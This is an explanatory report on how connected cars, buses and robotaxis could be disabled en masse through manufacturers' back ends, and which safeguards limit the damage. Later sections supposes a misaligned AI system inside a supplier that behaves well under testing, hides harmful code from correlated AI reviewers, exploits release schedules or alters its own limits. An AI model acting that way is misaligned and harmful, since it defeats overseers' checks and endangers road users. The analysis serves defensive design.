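States have more direct control over robotaxis, because an operator may need a state's permission to carry passengers without a driver. California used this authority in November 2026 to ban Waymo from freeways, and a state regulator had earlier asked the company how it would protect riders during disruptions. A permit covers the operator's whole fleet in that state, so officials can attach conditions that depend on the fleet's size. San Francisco, for example, has asked for emergency plans that grow with the fleet. Private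 cars need no such permit, so no equivalent check limits what a manufacturer with a million connected cars on the road could do to all of them at once.

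## Why have governments restricted vehicles because of who controls their software?

The company that maintains a vehicle's software usually keeps access to it for repairs, and could use that access to disable the vehicle. Some governments don't trust companies tied to a rival state with that power. The United States is banning most Chinese and Russian software from new passenger cars, starting with model year 2027. Norway's government wants public buyers to limit their reliance on Chinese buses, although it considers a Chinese attack on the buses unlikely.

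### Two buses in a mine

Ruter, which runs public transport in Oslo and the surrounding county of Akershus, had begun to worry about the electric buses it was buying. In August 2025, according to a photo caption in Newsday, it took two of them into a mine at Sandvika, west of Oslo, where the rock blocked radio signals. One was a new bus from the Chinese company Yutong, and the other was a three-year-old bus from the Dutch manufacturer VDL. The test was called Lion Cage, according to Bus-News.

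Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reports that the buses' cameras were not connected to the internet, so nobody could use them to watch passengers remotely. The VDL bus could not receive over-the-air updates, but the Yutong bus could, and its manufacturer had direct access to each vehicle for updates and diagnostics. This access included the control system for the battery and power supply, which was reachable through a Romanian SIM card. Ruter concluded that Yutong could, in theory, stop the bus or make it unusable.

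Newsday went further, reporting that the test "showed the manufacturer could remotely turn them off". Ruter described a route to the power system but didn't report that anyone had stopped a bus through it or that Yutong had ever misused it. The testers also found flaws in a Chinese update platform that Yutong uses. The provider has since fixed them, but an outsider might have exploited them even if Yutong was trustworthy.

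The test is weak evidence that a bus's ability to accept remote updates depends on its manufacturer's nationality, because it compared a new Chinese bus with an older Dutch one. A new Dutch bus might well accept them too.

Yutong called remote control "technically impossible", according to Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*. The company said that it sends updates only with the operator's explicit approval, and that they affect comfort, displays and diagnostics. RSIS's *Vehicles with OTA Capabilities* (2026), a commentary from a research institute in Singapore, also reports Yutong's assurance that the update system has no physical connection to the steering, propulsion or brakes. Ruter had not claimed that Yutong could steer a bus, but the two disagree about the power supply. Ruter's account seems more credible, because Ruter had examined a bus from its own fleet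 and had no obvious reason to find fault with it, whereas Yutong has sales to protect.

Ruter responded with stricter security requirements for future purchases and began developing firewalls to ensure local control of the buses. It also planned to delay signals to the buses so that it could examine updates before they were installed. Ruter thought the Yutong bus would be easy to isolate because its systems were not closely integrated and only one channel led to its critical functions. Experts compared its functions to those of a 2016 car. Ruter wanted to act before buses with more closely integrated systems arrived.

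A year later, Arild Tjomsland of the Lion Cage project and Hanne Nettum Breivik of ITS Norway, an association for transport technology, gave a less optimistic assessment. Breivik and Tjomsland (2026), in *ITS Norway mener*, point out that the test never demonstrated removing the SIM card, which others in the Norwegian debate had presented as a simple fix. They also write that manufacturers encrypt their updates and treat them as intellectual property. If so, an operator that delays an update gains time but may still be unable to tell what the update does.

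### Denmark and Britain

According to RSIS, Denmark's public fleet had 469 Chinese-made buses, 262 of them from Yutong, when Ruter published its results. Danish authorities promised an urgent study. In September 2026, Hemmer-Hansen reported in *Norske forskere kørte en kinesisk elbus ind i en nedlagt mine* that many electric buses on Danish roads could still be disabled over the internet. Movia, the country's largest public transport company, planned to tighten its security.

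British ministers took about half a year to reach a conclusion. In March 2026, a minister declined to disclose any findings until Parliament's Transport Committee had heard them (Parallel Parliament's *Buses* (2026)). Heidi Alexander, the transport secretary, wrote to the committee on May 22 that the government considered the risk under control, according to the summary in Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Secretary of State for Transport relating to connected buses* (2026). She said Yutong had made about 600 of England's 30,000 buses. The government's vehicle approval agency had found that Yutong's update procedures met official expectations because staff install the software in a workshop or garage, never remotely.

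Yutong's British dealer, Pelican, had already told the trade magazine routeone that over-the-air updates were not available on buses sold in Britain, and that it installed software only in person and with the operator's written permission. Pelican had introduced the in-person procedure earlier in 2025. RSIS reports that Singapore's transport authority also said its 20 Yutong buses had no over-the-air functions.

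A workshop rule is a strong protection against a sudden attack on a whole fleet, because somebody has to visit every bus. But it doesn't address all of Ruter's concerns, because Ruter also found remote access for diagnostics, and the assurances from Alexander and Pelican mainly concern updates. Still, the same make of bus can evidently be much riskier in one country than in another, depending on how the manufacturer and dealer set it up.

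### Norway's proposal to limit dependence

On August 19, 2026, Norway's transport ministry proposed new guidance for the counties that buy most of the country's bus services. Samferdselsdepartementet's *Forslag til endring i forskrift om utslippskrav til kjøretøy ved offentlig anskaffelse* (2026) recommends that a substantial share of public buses come from countries that cooperate with Norway on security, and that buyers use several manufacturers. The ministry also asked whether the government should set a maximum share for buses from other countries. Comments were due by November 19.

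The ministry argues that Norway would need buses in a crisis to evacuate civilians and move soldiers, and that an attack on one dominant supplier could disable a large part of the fleet. The supplier could also withhold parts or service. Norway's road administration estimates that, without action, buses from countries outside Norway's security partnerships will make up about 60 percent of the fleet by 2033. In England, Yutong's share is about 2 percent, which may help explain why the British government was content with workshop updates.

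Using several suppliers makes a partial failure more likely but a total failure much less likely. Suppose each supplier independently has a 1 percent chance of disabling all its buses in a given year. If one supplier provides the whole fleet, there is a 1 percent chance that every bus stops. If five suppliers each provide a fifth, the chance that at least one group stops rises to about 4.9 percent, but every bus stops only if all five suppliers fail in the same year, which is extremely unlikely. The average number of stopped buses is the same in both cases, but if a government needs buses to evacuate a town, losing a fifth of them is much easier to manage than losing them all.

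The ministry acknowledges that Norway's requirement for zero-emission city buses increased the share from countries outside its security partnerships. It now proposes an exemption for cases where security requires one, so that a county could buy a higher-emission bus from a partner country if it couldn't reasonably get an electric bus from one. Buying a Chinese diesel bus instead of a Chinese electric one would not help, because the weakness is in the software.

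Switching suppliers can also be expensive. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Leverandør krever halv milliard av Unibuss etter omstridt bussbytte* reports that a supplier is claiming up to 585 million kroner from the Norwegian operator Unibuss, which replaced planned buses from the Chinese manufacturer CRRC with Polish ones. Ruter had raised concerns about human rights and national security, but denies asking for the change. Unibuss disputes the claim.

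Similar ideas have appeared elsewhere in Europe. According to the Norwegian ministry, the European Commission has said it will explore ways to encourage companies in high-risk sectors to use at least two suppliers. *UK Moves to Block High-Risk Tech Suppliers From Critical Infrastructure* (Townsend, 2026) reports on late amendments to a British cybersecurity bill that would let ministers restrict risky technology providers. The bill concerns critical infrastructure in general rather than cars.

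### The American rule

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published its connected vehicle rule on January 16, 2025, which took effect on March 17. The rule covers the hardware that connects a car to the outside, such as the telematics unit, and the software that runs that connection or an automated driving system. It restricts these products if the company that makes or supplies them is owned or controlled by China or Russia, or subject to their jurisdiction or direction. Carmakers under Chinese or Russian control also need permission to sell connected cars in the United States, even if the parts come from elsewhere.

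The software restrictions start with model year 2027 and the hardware restrictions with model year 2030, or January 1, 2029 for parts without a model year. According to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the rule applies only to passenger vehicles under 10,001 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes). The rule therefore does not cover a city bus like the one Ruter tested. When BIS issued the rule, it said it expected to write a separate one for trucks and buses.

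The rule's exemption for older software suggests that BIS is most worried about suppliers that can keep changing the code. Software that a Chinese company supplied before March 17, 2026 may stay in use. But the restrictions apply if a foreign company supplies the same software after that date, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited FAQs on the Connected Vehicles Rule*. The exemption does not protect against a backdoor that was already in the software.

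Companies can also apply for permission to sell a restricted product. AsiaOne's *US connected-car rule prompts Ford, other automakers to seek licenses* (2026) reports that Ford did so for its Lincoln Nautilus, an SUV whose software American engineers develop but Chinese workers install. Volvo Cars needed permission because the Chinese company Geely owns most of it, and said in May 2026 that it had received it. The Commerce Department does not publish applications or decisions, so outsiders can't see what a company must do to get permission.

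In June 2026, BIS also began allowing suppliers to apply to have themselves and particular products listed in an Approved Supplier Registry. Carmakers may then use those products without asking for individual permission. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Updates Connected Vehicle Rule Authorizations* explains that BIS may first demand letters of assurance or an agreement on measures to reduce the risk. BIS's *General Authorization No. 3* (2026) states that the registry does not change the substance of the rule.

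Congress may go further. In July 2026 a Senate committee advanced a bill that would put most of the rule into law, add Iran and North Korea, and allow a ban on vehicles from any manufacturer more than 15 percent Chinese-owned (Li, 2026, *US senators clash over scope of Chinese connected-vehicle ban*). Some senators feared that the ownership limit would also affect European carmakers. The committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, warned that the bill needed substantial changes to become law.

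Starting January 1, 2027, a House version would ban the sale of vehicles designed or made mainly in the four countries. EconoTimes' *Teamsters Endorse Connected-Vehicle Security Bill With House Review Possible* reported on December 4 that the House might consider it the week of December 7. The restrictions would expire after 15 years unless the commerce secretary certified that national security still required them.

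### Is a supplier's nationality a good test?

Critics argue that a vehicle's origin is a poor guide to its security, and much of the evidence supports them. The Norwegian ministry writes that the weaknesses can affect all modern buses. The Jeep update that cut drivers' power in October 2025 came from a manufacturer that no American rule would treat as foreign-controlled in this sense. The flaws that Shah and Curry found were on carmakers' own servers. Breivik and Tjomsland conclude that buyers have to trust the manufacturer whatever country it comes from, because it alone controls the updates.

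Origin is also hard to define. Before the American rule was final, a trade association for parts suppliers asked whether the rule would apply "to a single line of code", since teams around the world write vehicle software together. According to AsiaOne, the tyre company Pirelli warned that one of its products risked a ban because of a large Chinese shareholder. Such a shareholding might matter at a company that sends commands to cars, but the danger from a tyre is much less obvious.

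Another objection is that nobody has shown that China sabotaged a vehicle. A routeone headline, *‘Kill switch’ hysteria for electric bus fleets*, dismisses the fear, and even the Norwegian ministry thinks Chinese actors are unlikely to attack Chinese makes. Such an attack would probably ruin the manufacturer's exports. Yutong has about 110,000 buses in 130 countries and regions, according to RSIS, and few foreign cities would buy more if it disabled a fleet.

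Trade concerns also shape these restrictions. Senator Bernie Moreno, the lead sponsor of the American bill, said the country would not "commit industrial suicide" by giving up the industry to China. Li describes the bill as a response to both carmakers' fear of cheaper Chinese competitors and officials' fears about data. The Norwegian guidance would treat some countries as security partners because trade agreements oblige Norway to open its bus purchases to them, which may be legally necessary but doesn't make the buses safer.

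Norway's National Security Authority accepts that a European bus may contain Chinese parts, but it considers the opportunity for harm greater when nearly the whole supply chain, especially its later stages, is in a country outside Norway's partnerships. This is reasonable, because the company that writes a bus's updates has more control over it than a company that sells one chip. The authority also warns that suppliers can hide backdoors in digital components for later use, so inspection is not a reliable alternative to restrictions.

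They also argue that the lack of sabotage so far does not show that the buses are safe. A state that planned to disable buses only in a war would leave them alone in peacetime, as an honest supplier would. If both are certain to behave well in peacetime, ten years of peace without sabotage provide no evidence about which kind of supplier a country has bought from. A country that waited for the first attack before acting would also still have the buses for years, because replacing a fleet takes a long time.

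That answer justifies caution, but not every restriction. Good behaviour can't disprove the suspicion, so governments could use it to exclude almost any foreign competitor. The Norwegian proposal handles this better than the American bill because it aims to limit dependence and leaves some room for Chinese buses, while the bill excludes Chinese vehicles altogether. However, Norway has less of a car industry to protect, which may make restraint easier for its government.

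### An untrusted supplier and an untrusted AI

A hostile supplier and a misaligned AI system pose a similar problem because either may already hold valid keys and could behave well until it had a reason not to. The argument about ten peaceful years therefore also applies to an AI system that behaves well during testing but would act differently once it could control a fleet.

Some of the protections also work against a compromised AI system. If every update requires a workshop visit, neither a hostile executive nor an AI system at the manufacturer can disable a fleet overnight with an update. The AI system might still put harmful code into an update that mechanics unknowingly install, but this would be slower, and somebody might notice trouble in the first few buses. Using several suppliers also helps, unless they all use the same AI system to write or release their updates. In that case,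 the five suppliers in the example above could fail together, and the city would lose most of the benefit of buying from different companies.

The American tests of ownership and control work poorly against compromised AI. A wholly American supplier that gives an AI system authority over its updates still passes, whatever the system might do, because the company's ownership has not changed. The rule also barely covers insiders. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Releases More FAQs on the Connected Vehicles Rule* explains that the nationality of employees or contractors does not by itself make a company foreign-controlled. That is fair to the employees, but an AI system inside a supplier is more like an employee than an owner, and the rule has no test of whether such a system can be trusted.

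BIS could partly close this gap through its registry. Before listing a supplier, it could ask which AI systems can change or release the supplier's software, and require the company to report any new ones. But nobody can look up an AI system's goals the way a government can look up who owns a company, and a new round of training might alter those goals within weeks, while ownership usually changes slowly.

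Deterrence is also less likely to work against a misaligned AI system than against a government. China's government would have to weigh an attack on foreign buses against lost exports and retaliation, which might not matter to the AI system.

A rule based on origin can therefore block safe software and allow unsafe software. The American rule would keep out a Chinese company's driving model even if it was safe, unless BIS gave permission. It would let in an American company's model with a hidden backdoor, like the ones researchers have created by tampering with training data, because the backdoor would not change who owned the company.

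## Which isolation measures limit the damage?

The best isolation measures limit what any sender can do to a fleet, even one with valid keys. They include capping how many vehicles an account can command, releasing updates in waves, and giving each car a simple monitor that can overrule the driving software. These measures work against hackers, misaligned AI systems and honest mistakes, whereas a signature check stops only senders without a key. Most of the evidence comes from ordinary faults and other industries, since no carmaker is publicly known to have tested its defences against an AI system that held the carmaker's keys.

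### Barriers between the data link and the brakes

In many cars, a gateway routes messages between parts of the in-vehicle network and passes on only those its rules allow, which separates the data link from the driving functions. *Process-Mining of Hypertraces* (2026), a paper on checking such networks mathematically, describes a simplified version of a real layout. The telematics unit is in an internet-facing part of the network, and critical units such as the battery controller or the driving system are in an inner part. An intruder who has taken over the telematics unit must still get past the gateway to reach the critical units.

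A gateway has to let some messages through, or features such as remote start wouldn't work. In the Jeeps that lost power in October 2025, a fault in the telematics unit's software could make the hybrid control processor reset, so any separation between the two was not enough. Software-defined vehicles may have less separation, because their functions share a few computers. Sghaier and colleagues warn of attackers moving from a minor system, such as entertainment, to collision avoidance. A carmaker can keep separate hardware for the brakes, but it loses some of the savings that made the shared design attractive.

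Gateways also have software flaws. *CAN Disabler* (2026) argues that the software on gateways and internet-connected units is hard to make reliable because these units are relatively large. It proposes a hardware device that prevents them from sending unauthorised messages. If no update can change the device's list of permitted messages, it also blocks unauthorised messages when the manufacturer's own back end is compromised. But a new feature might then require a workshop visit.

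Authenticated messages address a different weakness, which is that a control unit on an ordinary CAN bus cannot verify which other unit sent a message. Authentication adds a short code that only a holder of the right secret key can compute, so the brakes can reject a message forged by the stereo. The brakes will still accept messages from a unit that holds the key, even if an intruder controls it. The codes also take up some of the eight bytes of data, at most, that a classic CAN message carries, and a mechanic who replaces a control unit has to install its keys in the new one.

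Authentication does not stop an attacker from blocking messages, and researchers have neglected that problem. *SoK* (2025), a review of 107 papers on defending the CAN bus, found that only five focused on availability, although it was the second most common target of attacks. Some easily repeated attacks on availability have no effective defence. One design, CANARY, uses relays to disconnect sections of the bus in turn until it locates the attacker, but it may also cut off healthy units in the same section, and it is relatively expensive and slow to respond. This gap matters for fleets because a car whose control units cannot communicate may stop.

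Secure start-up checks a control unit's software against a signature each time the unit switches on and blocks anything altered. This stops an intruder from leaving permanent changes in the car. Like the check for trusted code that David Manheim proposed, it accepts harmful code that the manufacturer has signed, and an error could keep every car from starting. It also doesn't detect interference that begins after the check.

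The protection each of these barriers provides is hard to measure. *Evaluating Vulnerabilities of Connected Vehicles Under Cyber Attacks by Attack-Defense Tree* (Mollah, Wang and Fang, 2025) lists 12 defences, including gateways and secure start-up, and calculates how much they reduce a car's vulnerability. The calculation uses weights that the researchers chose themselves, such as 1.00 for a weak point with no defence and 0.50 for one with at least one. The resulting scores can help an engineer spot an unprotected part, but they don't measure how often a defence stops a real attack.

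### A monitor that can overrule the driving software

All of these barriers check where a message or a program came from. A brake unit could also check whether an order makes sense, for instance by refusing to lock the wheels at high speed on a clear road, even if the order has a valid signature. Mollah and colleagues include such plausibility checks among their 12 defences.

The Simplex architecture applies the same idea to a whole driving system. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts. A high-performance controller, which may be a neural network, normally drives, but nobody can guarantee that it is safe. A second controller is less capable but safe, and a monitor switches control between the two while the system runs. Engineers originally developed the design to try out complex new controllers and to update software on running systems.

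Such a monitor can work against a hidden backdoor, a bad update or a misaligned model, provided it can detect the danger independently. Engineers can also examine a simple monitor far more thoroughly than a neural network. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends such checks as a practical complement to testing and proof, because nobody can yet completely verify a realistic system that includes learned components.

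A simple monitor that cannot distinguish steam from a wall has to brake for both, which makes the car drive worse. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) call the limited performance of monitors a major bottleneck. They let the monitor use some of the neural network's output, which designs of this type normally forbid, and derive conditions under which the safety guarantees still hold. A carmaker worried about compromised AI would have to check that those conditions also cover a network that gives deliberately misleading output.

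Most monitors also check for only a narrow range of dangers. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that earlier work concentrates on avoiding collisions, staying on the drivable surface and ensuring the next manoeuvre is possible. A car that drives flawlessly to the wrong place would pass all three checks, and one that brakes gently and stops in a live lane might too. The paper proposes also checking whether high-level commands leave the vehicle able to reach its checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and stay within its remaining budget. This check needs reliable information about where the car is supposed to go, which a robotaxi normally gets from the back end.

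A monitor is independent only if no single update can replace both it and the driving model. A manufacturer could protect the monitor with separate offline keys, or make it impossible to change over the air. With the second option, fixing a mistake in the monitor would require a workshop visit for every car. This would be a nuisance for an operator with a few thousand robotaxis and an enormous job for a manufacturer with a million private cars.

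### Controls that work without software or a connection

A remote sender cannot override some controls in the car, such as Elon Musk's proposed button for occupants, a mechanical door handle, or a switch that physically disconnects the motor's power. These are good last defences because they do not depend on cryptographic keys or the back end. But somebody has to be in the car and recognise the danger in time. Passengers may also use them by accident or as a joke, and cutting a car's power on a motorway is itself dangerous.

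For an empty robotaxi, the nearest equivalent is a control that the police or firefighters can use. California rules adopted on April 28, 2026 (California State Assembly, *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations*, 2026) require operators to give first responders access to manual override systems and answer their calls within 30 seconds (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*). Dispatchers had waited far longer on Waymo's hotline during the San Francisco blackout. A manual override may still run on software, and it would not help much with a thousand robotaxis across a city, because a firefighter can move only one car at a time.

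If cars can drive safely without a connection, fewer need rescuing when the connection fails. China's draft standard would require this ability. It protects against a failed server, a broken mobile network and an attacker who blocks the signal, but not against a harmful command. To drive this way, a car needs good maps and enough computing power on board, and its software has to make some decisions that the operator would rather leave to a person.

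Smith and Matt Wansley have called for emergency plans that cover lost communications, overwhelmed remote assistants and vehicles that block roads. But the first global rules for driverless systems left out both remote assistance and connectivity, according to a UN expert group's list of omitted topics reported in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS IWG*.

### Limits at the back end

A manufacturer's cheapest protection is to leave dangerous commands out of the back end. If the back end has no command for stopping moving cars, an intruder cannot send one. But the manufacturer gives up the command's legitimate uses, such as ending a police pursuit of a stolen car, and an update could still add the command later.

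Offline keys, which Uptane already uses, help protect software updates but add some work to each release. The keyholders may still sign harmful software without recognising it, and remote commands usually don't need these keys. A manufacturer could require a second person's approval for its most dangerous commands, but this would be impractical for routine ones such as locking a door.

For ordinary commands, a cap on how many vehicles each staff account can control is more practical. If a company sets the cap at 100 vehicles an hour, an intruder with one account would need 10,000 hours, or nearly 14 months, to reach a million vehicles. With 50 accounts, the intruder would need a little over eight days. That is still long enough for somebody to notice, though the intruder could reach 5,000 vehicles in the first hour.

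Limiting the number of commands each account can send doesn't work if an intruder can sign in as every customer, as Shubham Shah and Sam Curry could at two carmakers, because each account would send only one or two commands. A company therefore also needs a cap on total commands, based on normal traffic and preferably broken down by district, because a thousand immobilised cars could block a city centre, while the same number spread across a continent would mostly affect their owners. A separate system has to enforce the cap so that an AI system can't change its own limit.

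There is little public evidence on caps for vehicle commands. CDLLife reports a related measure in California, where new rules let officials limit the size of a driverless fleet, where it drives and how fast when public safety requires it. The cap on fleet size limits the number of cars on the road but doesn't limit how many of them one account can command.

A company can also split its fleet among separate command systems, as the 2019 gridlock study recommended. If a million cars were split evenly among ten systems, a break-in at one would reach 100,000 of them. This works only if the systems have different keys and administrators, and even then a flaw in software they all use could let an attacker into all of them. The company also has to pay for ten sets of servers and the people to run them.

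The best public example of splitting comes from Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that suffered two global outages in late 2025 and finished a programme of repairs the following spring. It now runs independent copies of some services for different groups of customers. Changes go first to customers who don't pay, and reach the most critical groups more slowly. Cloudflare expects that a bad change to one of its main services would now affect only a small percentage of its free customers before the system detected and reversed it. The company updated this service more than 50 times in one week, so the method evidently doesn't prevent frequent updates.

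Logs speed up recovery and help investigators find out who or what sent a command, though they don't block anything. The system that sends commands must not be able to rewrite the logs. One method is to include a hash of the previous entry in each new one, so that changing an old entry breaks the chain, and to send copies immediately to a separate organisation. The sender can still write a false entry, so it helps if the cars keep their own record of the commands they receive. Storage costs money, and a detailed log of commands shows where customers have been.

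Recall reports show how useful update records are after an ordinary fault. According to NHTSA's report on the Jeeps, the company used its update records to work out which cars to recall. Rivian's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-783* (2023) describes the same method. Both companies could trust their own records. After an attack from inside the back end, they would need a second copy to check whether those records were still reliable.

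### An update for a million cars

Staged release, also called canary release, has better evidence behind it than most of these measures. Tesla seems to have used it for years. *Towards Continuous Integration and Continuous Delivery in the Automotive Industry* (2016) examined records that owners of more than 1,000 Teslas had uploaded, and found a form of staged release in the company's updates.

Suppose a manufacturer has a million cars, all online, and each installs an update as soon as the company offers it. The update contains a fault that disables any car that installs it. The company can send it to the whole fleet at once, or in three waves, two days apart, that bring the total to 1, 10 and then 100 percent of the fleet. The damage depends on the detection delay, which here means the time from the first installation until the company halts the release.

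| Detection delay | Cars disabled if all receive it at once | Cars disabled if it goes out in waves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| 3 days | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| 5 days | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

The waves save 990,000 cars if the company notices the fault after one day, but none if it takes five days, because the last wave has already gone out by then. The gap between waves therefore has to be longer than the time the company needs to notice a fault. In practice, installation takes time, which reduces the losses with or without waves. If installations were spread evenly over the ten days after each release, a company that noticed the fault after one day would lose 100,000 cars by releasing to everyone at once, and 1,000 by starting with a wave of 1 percent.

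Fast detection can limit how many vehicles a faulty update reaches. On November 13, 2023, Rivian, an American maker of electric cars, released an update that could leave drivers without control of the windscreen defroster. Green Car Reports found that Rivian halted the release within 90 minutes, by which time about 3 percent of customers had a faulty version. That was 1,463 vehicles. The company released a repair two days later, and all the affected vehicles had it by November 19. In a fleet of a million cars, a faulty update that reached the same share would still affect 30,000.

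Staged release catches only faults that appear before the next wave of cars gets the update. If a fault appears in one car in 100,000 each day, a first wave of 10,000 cars running for two days has about an 18 percent chance of producing even one case. A second wave of 100,000 cars raises the chance to about 86 percent, but someone must still recognise a single strange breakdown as a fault in the update. A fault that appears only in freezing weather won't show up in July, however many waves there are. Harmful code can also wait until a date after the last wave, so staged release is a much better defence against mistakes than against a patient attacker or an AI system that knows the schedule.

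The first wave should also resemble the rest of the fleet. If it contains only employees' new cars in one sunny city, it provides little evidence about ten-year-old cars in the mountains. Drawing cars from many regions also limits the damage a wave can do. The second wave still has 100,000 cars, and they would do far more harm if they all stopped in the same city.

Waiting leaves cars exposed when the update fixes a security flaw. In the example, 900,000 owners wait four days for the fix, and criminals may study the new software on the first cars to find the flaw. CISA, FBI and ACSC's *Safe Software Deployment* (2024), guidance from American and Australian security agencies, advises companies to decide how fast urgent security fixes should go out compared with routine changes. A company that allows a faster route for emergencies needs to control who can declare one, or an intruder will declare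 emergencies to send malicious updates by that route.

Updating in waves also leaves a fleet running several software versions at once. *Safety Analysis of CPSs Over-the-air Updates* (2026) warns that successive updates create many combinations, each of which needs its own tests. If ten control units can each run either of two versions, there are 1,024 combinations. According to the paper, a modern vehicle or industrial system has between 70 and 150 control units.

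Companies sometimes release software in stages but send out settings changes all at once. In July 2024, a faulty file from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that new versions of its program went first to its own staff and then to early adopters, but the faulty file was a configuration update, which skipped those stages. A bug in an automatic checker let the file through. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but by then it had reached 8.5 million devices, according to CRN's *CrowdStrike*. Cloudflare had the same weakness. Its settings changes used to spread worldwide within seconds, but the company now releases them gradually too, according to InfoQ (2026).

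Fleets also have settings of this kind, such as the one Waymo uses for blacked-out regions. The Jeep recall report describes the interim repair as a change to "backend policy", so the manufacturer could alter the cars' behaviour without a full update. Such settings are valuable in an emergency, but if a carmaker stages its software updates and sends settings to every car at once, a harmful settings change can still reach the whole fleet.

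### When the approvers are AI systems

Requiring several approvals protects a fleet if the approvers make different mistakes. Suppose two reviewers each miss 10 percent of harmful updates. If their mistakes are independent, both miss the same update only 1 percent of the time. If they are two copies of one model that always give the same answer, both miss it 10 percent of the time, so the second approval adds no protection.

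Real pairs of AI models fall somewhere in between. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for the chance that both accept the same false claim:

$$P(\text{both wrong}) = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the reviewers' error rates, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, from 0 for independent mistakes to 1 for identical reviewers. With error rates of 10 percent and a correlation of 0.36, both reviewers are wrong about 4.2 percent of the time. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to about 3.3 percent. Halving both error rates while keeping the correlation at 0.36 reduces it to about 2 percent.

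Researchers tested 15 models, reading each model's judgment of simple claims from its internal activity. Pairs from the same family had a correlation of 0.36, and pairs from different families 0.26. Yet the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for different-family pairs, at 8.9 percent compared with 9.8 percent for same-family pairs. With another way of reading the models, it was slightly higher for different-family pairs, at 8.9 percent compared with 8.4 percent. A carmaker that buys its second reviewer from a different company therefore gets less protection than it might expect.

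Adding more reviewers soon stops helping. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine AI judges from seven families carried about as much information as two independent ones. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labelling products for online shops, used the same method on 21 judge configurations:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}$$

With 21 judges and an average correlation of 0.36, the panel was equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. At that correlation, three AI approvers would be equivalent to about 1.7, and adding more could never raise the total above 2.8. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found especially high correlation among accurate models and among those from the same developer.

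A study of code review comes closer to a carmaker's work. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 116 programming problems to two AI systems, Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex GPT-5.5. One system wrote a program, then either the same system or the other reviewed it without running it and could rewrite it.

| Writer | Programs that passed without review | After review by Claude | After review by Codex |
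|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| Codex | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

Claude's programs did not improve when Claude reviewed them, and they got worse when Codex did, because Codex broke more working programs than it repaired. So a reviewer's skill mattered as much as its independence. Song (2026) likewise found in *When Does a Second Model Help?* that small, cheap models from another family were no better as reviewers than the original model. The damage Codex did also suggests that a reviewer should be able to reject an update but not edit it, since an edit is new code that someone else has to check.

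These experiments measured unintentional mistakes in short tasks. A misaligned AI system that deliberately hid harmful code might put it where a reviewer of the same kind would not look, and a copy of the system might share its goals as well as its blind spots. The correlation could then be close to 1 for deliberate harm, whatever it is for ordinary errors. An outsider may also be able to influence several reviewers at once. *The End of Code Review* (2026), which argues that AI agents can replace human inspection, concedes that code may contain instructions that manipulate the agent reading it. The paper recommends requiring agreement among several agents, possibly based on different models, but the results on correlated errors make this a weak guarantee for brake software.

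Checks on a software update are more independent when they work in different ways. A person can read the code, a machine can run it on a real brake, and a mathematical proof can rule out certain errors. None of these checks is perfect, but they are unlikely to fail for the same reason as a language model. A person who reads only an AI system's summary of the update is a much weaker check, because the summary may be misleading.

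Gorbett and colleagues also offer an easy test for AI reviewers. Each reviewer judges a statement and its opposite at separate times, such as "this update can change the braking force" and "this update cannot change the braking force". If two reviewers accept both statements, they share a mistake, which people can detect without knowing which statement is true. The test misses reviewers that consistently accept only the false statement, so passing it doesn't prove a reviewer is reliable.

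AI reviewers are still worth having because they can read far more code than people can. The safest way to use them is to let them block a release but not approve one. Similarly, Cloudflare's AI reviewers flag code that may break the company's rules, which triggers an additional review by people. With this approach, false alarms would delay a carmaker's releases, but a compromised reviewer could at worst hold up a repair or fail to flag a problem, and the other checks would still be in place.

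### Cutting the connection

If a company suspects that something is misusing its back end, it can disconnect the back end from the cars, but then it can't repair them remotely. Jeep's interim fix and Rivian's new software both arrived over the data link. Without that link, owners would have to take their cars to a workshop. If 1,000 workshops could each handle 20 cars a day, a million cars would take 50 days, whereas Rivian repaired its 1,463 vehicles within four days of releasing the new software.

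The harm caused by disconnecting a fleet depends on the kind of vehicles in it. Most private cars drive normally without their manufacturer's servers, so in a few hours offline their owners would lose little more than their app and some online services. A driverless fleet may need remote assistance within minutes. During the San Francisco blackout, slow replies were enough to leave robotaxis waiting at junctions. Disconnecting a few thousand robotaxis as a precaution is therefore riskier than disconnecting a million private cars, unless the robotaxis can find a safe place to park by themselves.

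A partial disconnection is usually better than a complete one. The company could switch off remote commands but still let cars download software that several people have approved with offline keys. This would stop an AI system that had misused a command account, while still allowing the company to send repairs. If the same system had also written the repair, the company would need a trusted older version of the software or a workshop visit. Ruter's plan to delay signals to its buses is another compromise.

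Someone also has to decide when to disconnect. A compromised system in the back end might never do it, and if each car decides for itself, a false alarm could disconnect a whole fleet at once. Security staff outside the team that runs the back end are a more sensible choice, and they need a switch that the back end's software cannot disable.

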